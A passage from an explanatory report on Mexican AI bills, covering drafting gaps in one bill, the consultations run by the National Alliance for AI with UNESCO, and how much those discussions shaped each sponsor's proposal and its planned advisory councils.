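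The text also needs more work before anyone could apply it. The definition of equity in Article 5-VII breaks off mid-sentence, Article 5-XXIX is blank, and Articles 67 and 69 create the same alert system for children. A committee could easily correct these mistakes, but they suggest that the sponsors submitted the bill in a hurry.

### Who took part in the discussions

The National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, which worked with the Green Party senator Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruiz, organised much of the consultation in 2023 and 2024. From June 2023, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helped it assess what Mexico needed in policy, regulation and ethical standards by providing technical support. UNESCO based the assessment on its recommendation on AI ethics and says a team from the organisation Centro-i, led by Elena Estavillo, helped carry it out.

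Vocero reported that specialists at a session on innovation and industry argued that regulation would not slow innovation. One of them, Itzul Girón, president of a council on data and emerging technologies, described work on a framework for "autonomous cognitive agents". Participants in a session on the same theme complained that Mexico lacked both investment and rules, according to Vocero. It also reported that José Luis Ponce López of the national association of universities wanted a robust legal framework, and that an official of the data protection authority thought Congress had to reform data protection law too. Lagunes also got the acting head of the telecommunications regulator to attend an event with companies, academics and civil society, Vocero reported.

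The effect of these discussions on the bills is hard to find. Loyola Vera submitted his in May 2023, before the Alliance began its work with UNESCO. He relied on a memorandum from a policy foundation and an interview with Rodolfo Loyola, who had made an audiovisual project on the history of AI. Madero submitted his in November, during the Alliance's work, but the access dates in his list of sources are all from May and June, so he probably wrote most of the text before the Alliance's sessions could have influenced it.

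The later sponsors had more opportunity to use the results. Jiménez Godoy and her colleagues credit standards from UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Commission, but do not mention the Alliance in their explanatory statement. UNESCO's role in both could explain some similarities, though its recommendation on AI ethics had been public since 2021.

Ruiz Ruiz does not mention the Alliance or the commission's discussions either. Her long section on personal data fits what the data protection official had wanted, and the ministry of science in her bill would coordinate research funding, but she commits no money to it. The overview of AI in Mexico that she cites several times is a more likely influence. Her case for an agency based on digital development, innovation and emerging technologies resembles the recommendations of a British embassy study, which also proposed an AI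 agency, according to Energía a Debate. She does not credit the embassy, so the resemblance only suggests that the study influenced her.

Participation in Congress's own discussions is harder to measure. Vocero's *México avanza hacia ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that working groups would continue for several weeks and that a committee report should follow before the session ended. Several civil society organisations had expressed interest in taking part. If they were still waiting to join, that timetable left them little time to influence the text, but Congress did not keep to it.

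Some sponsors instead built consultation into the institutions they proposed. Loyola Vera reserved two of his council's 14 seats for civil society and two for business. Jiménez Godoy's council would include academics, companies, civil society, Indigenous peoples and technology communities, but Article 15 does not set the number of seats for each. Article 16 leaves how members are appointed to the council's own statute, so it is unclear who would choose the first members.
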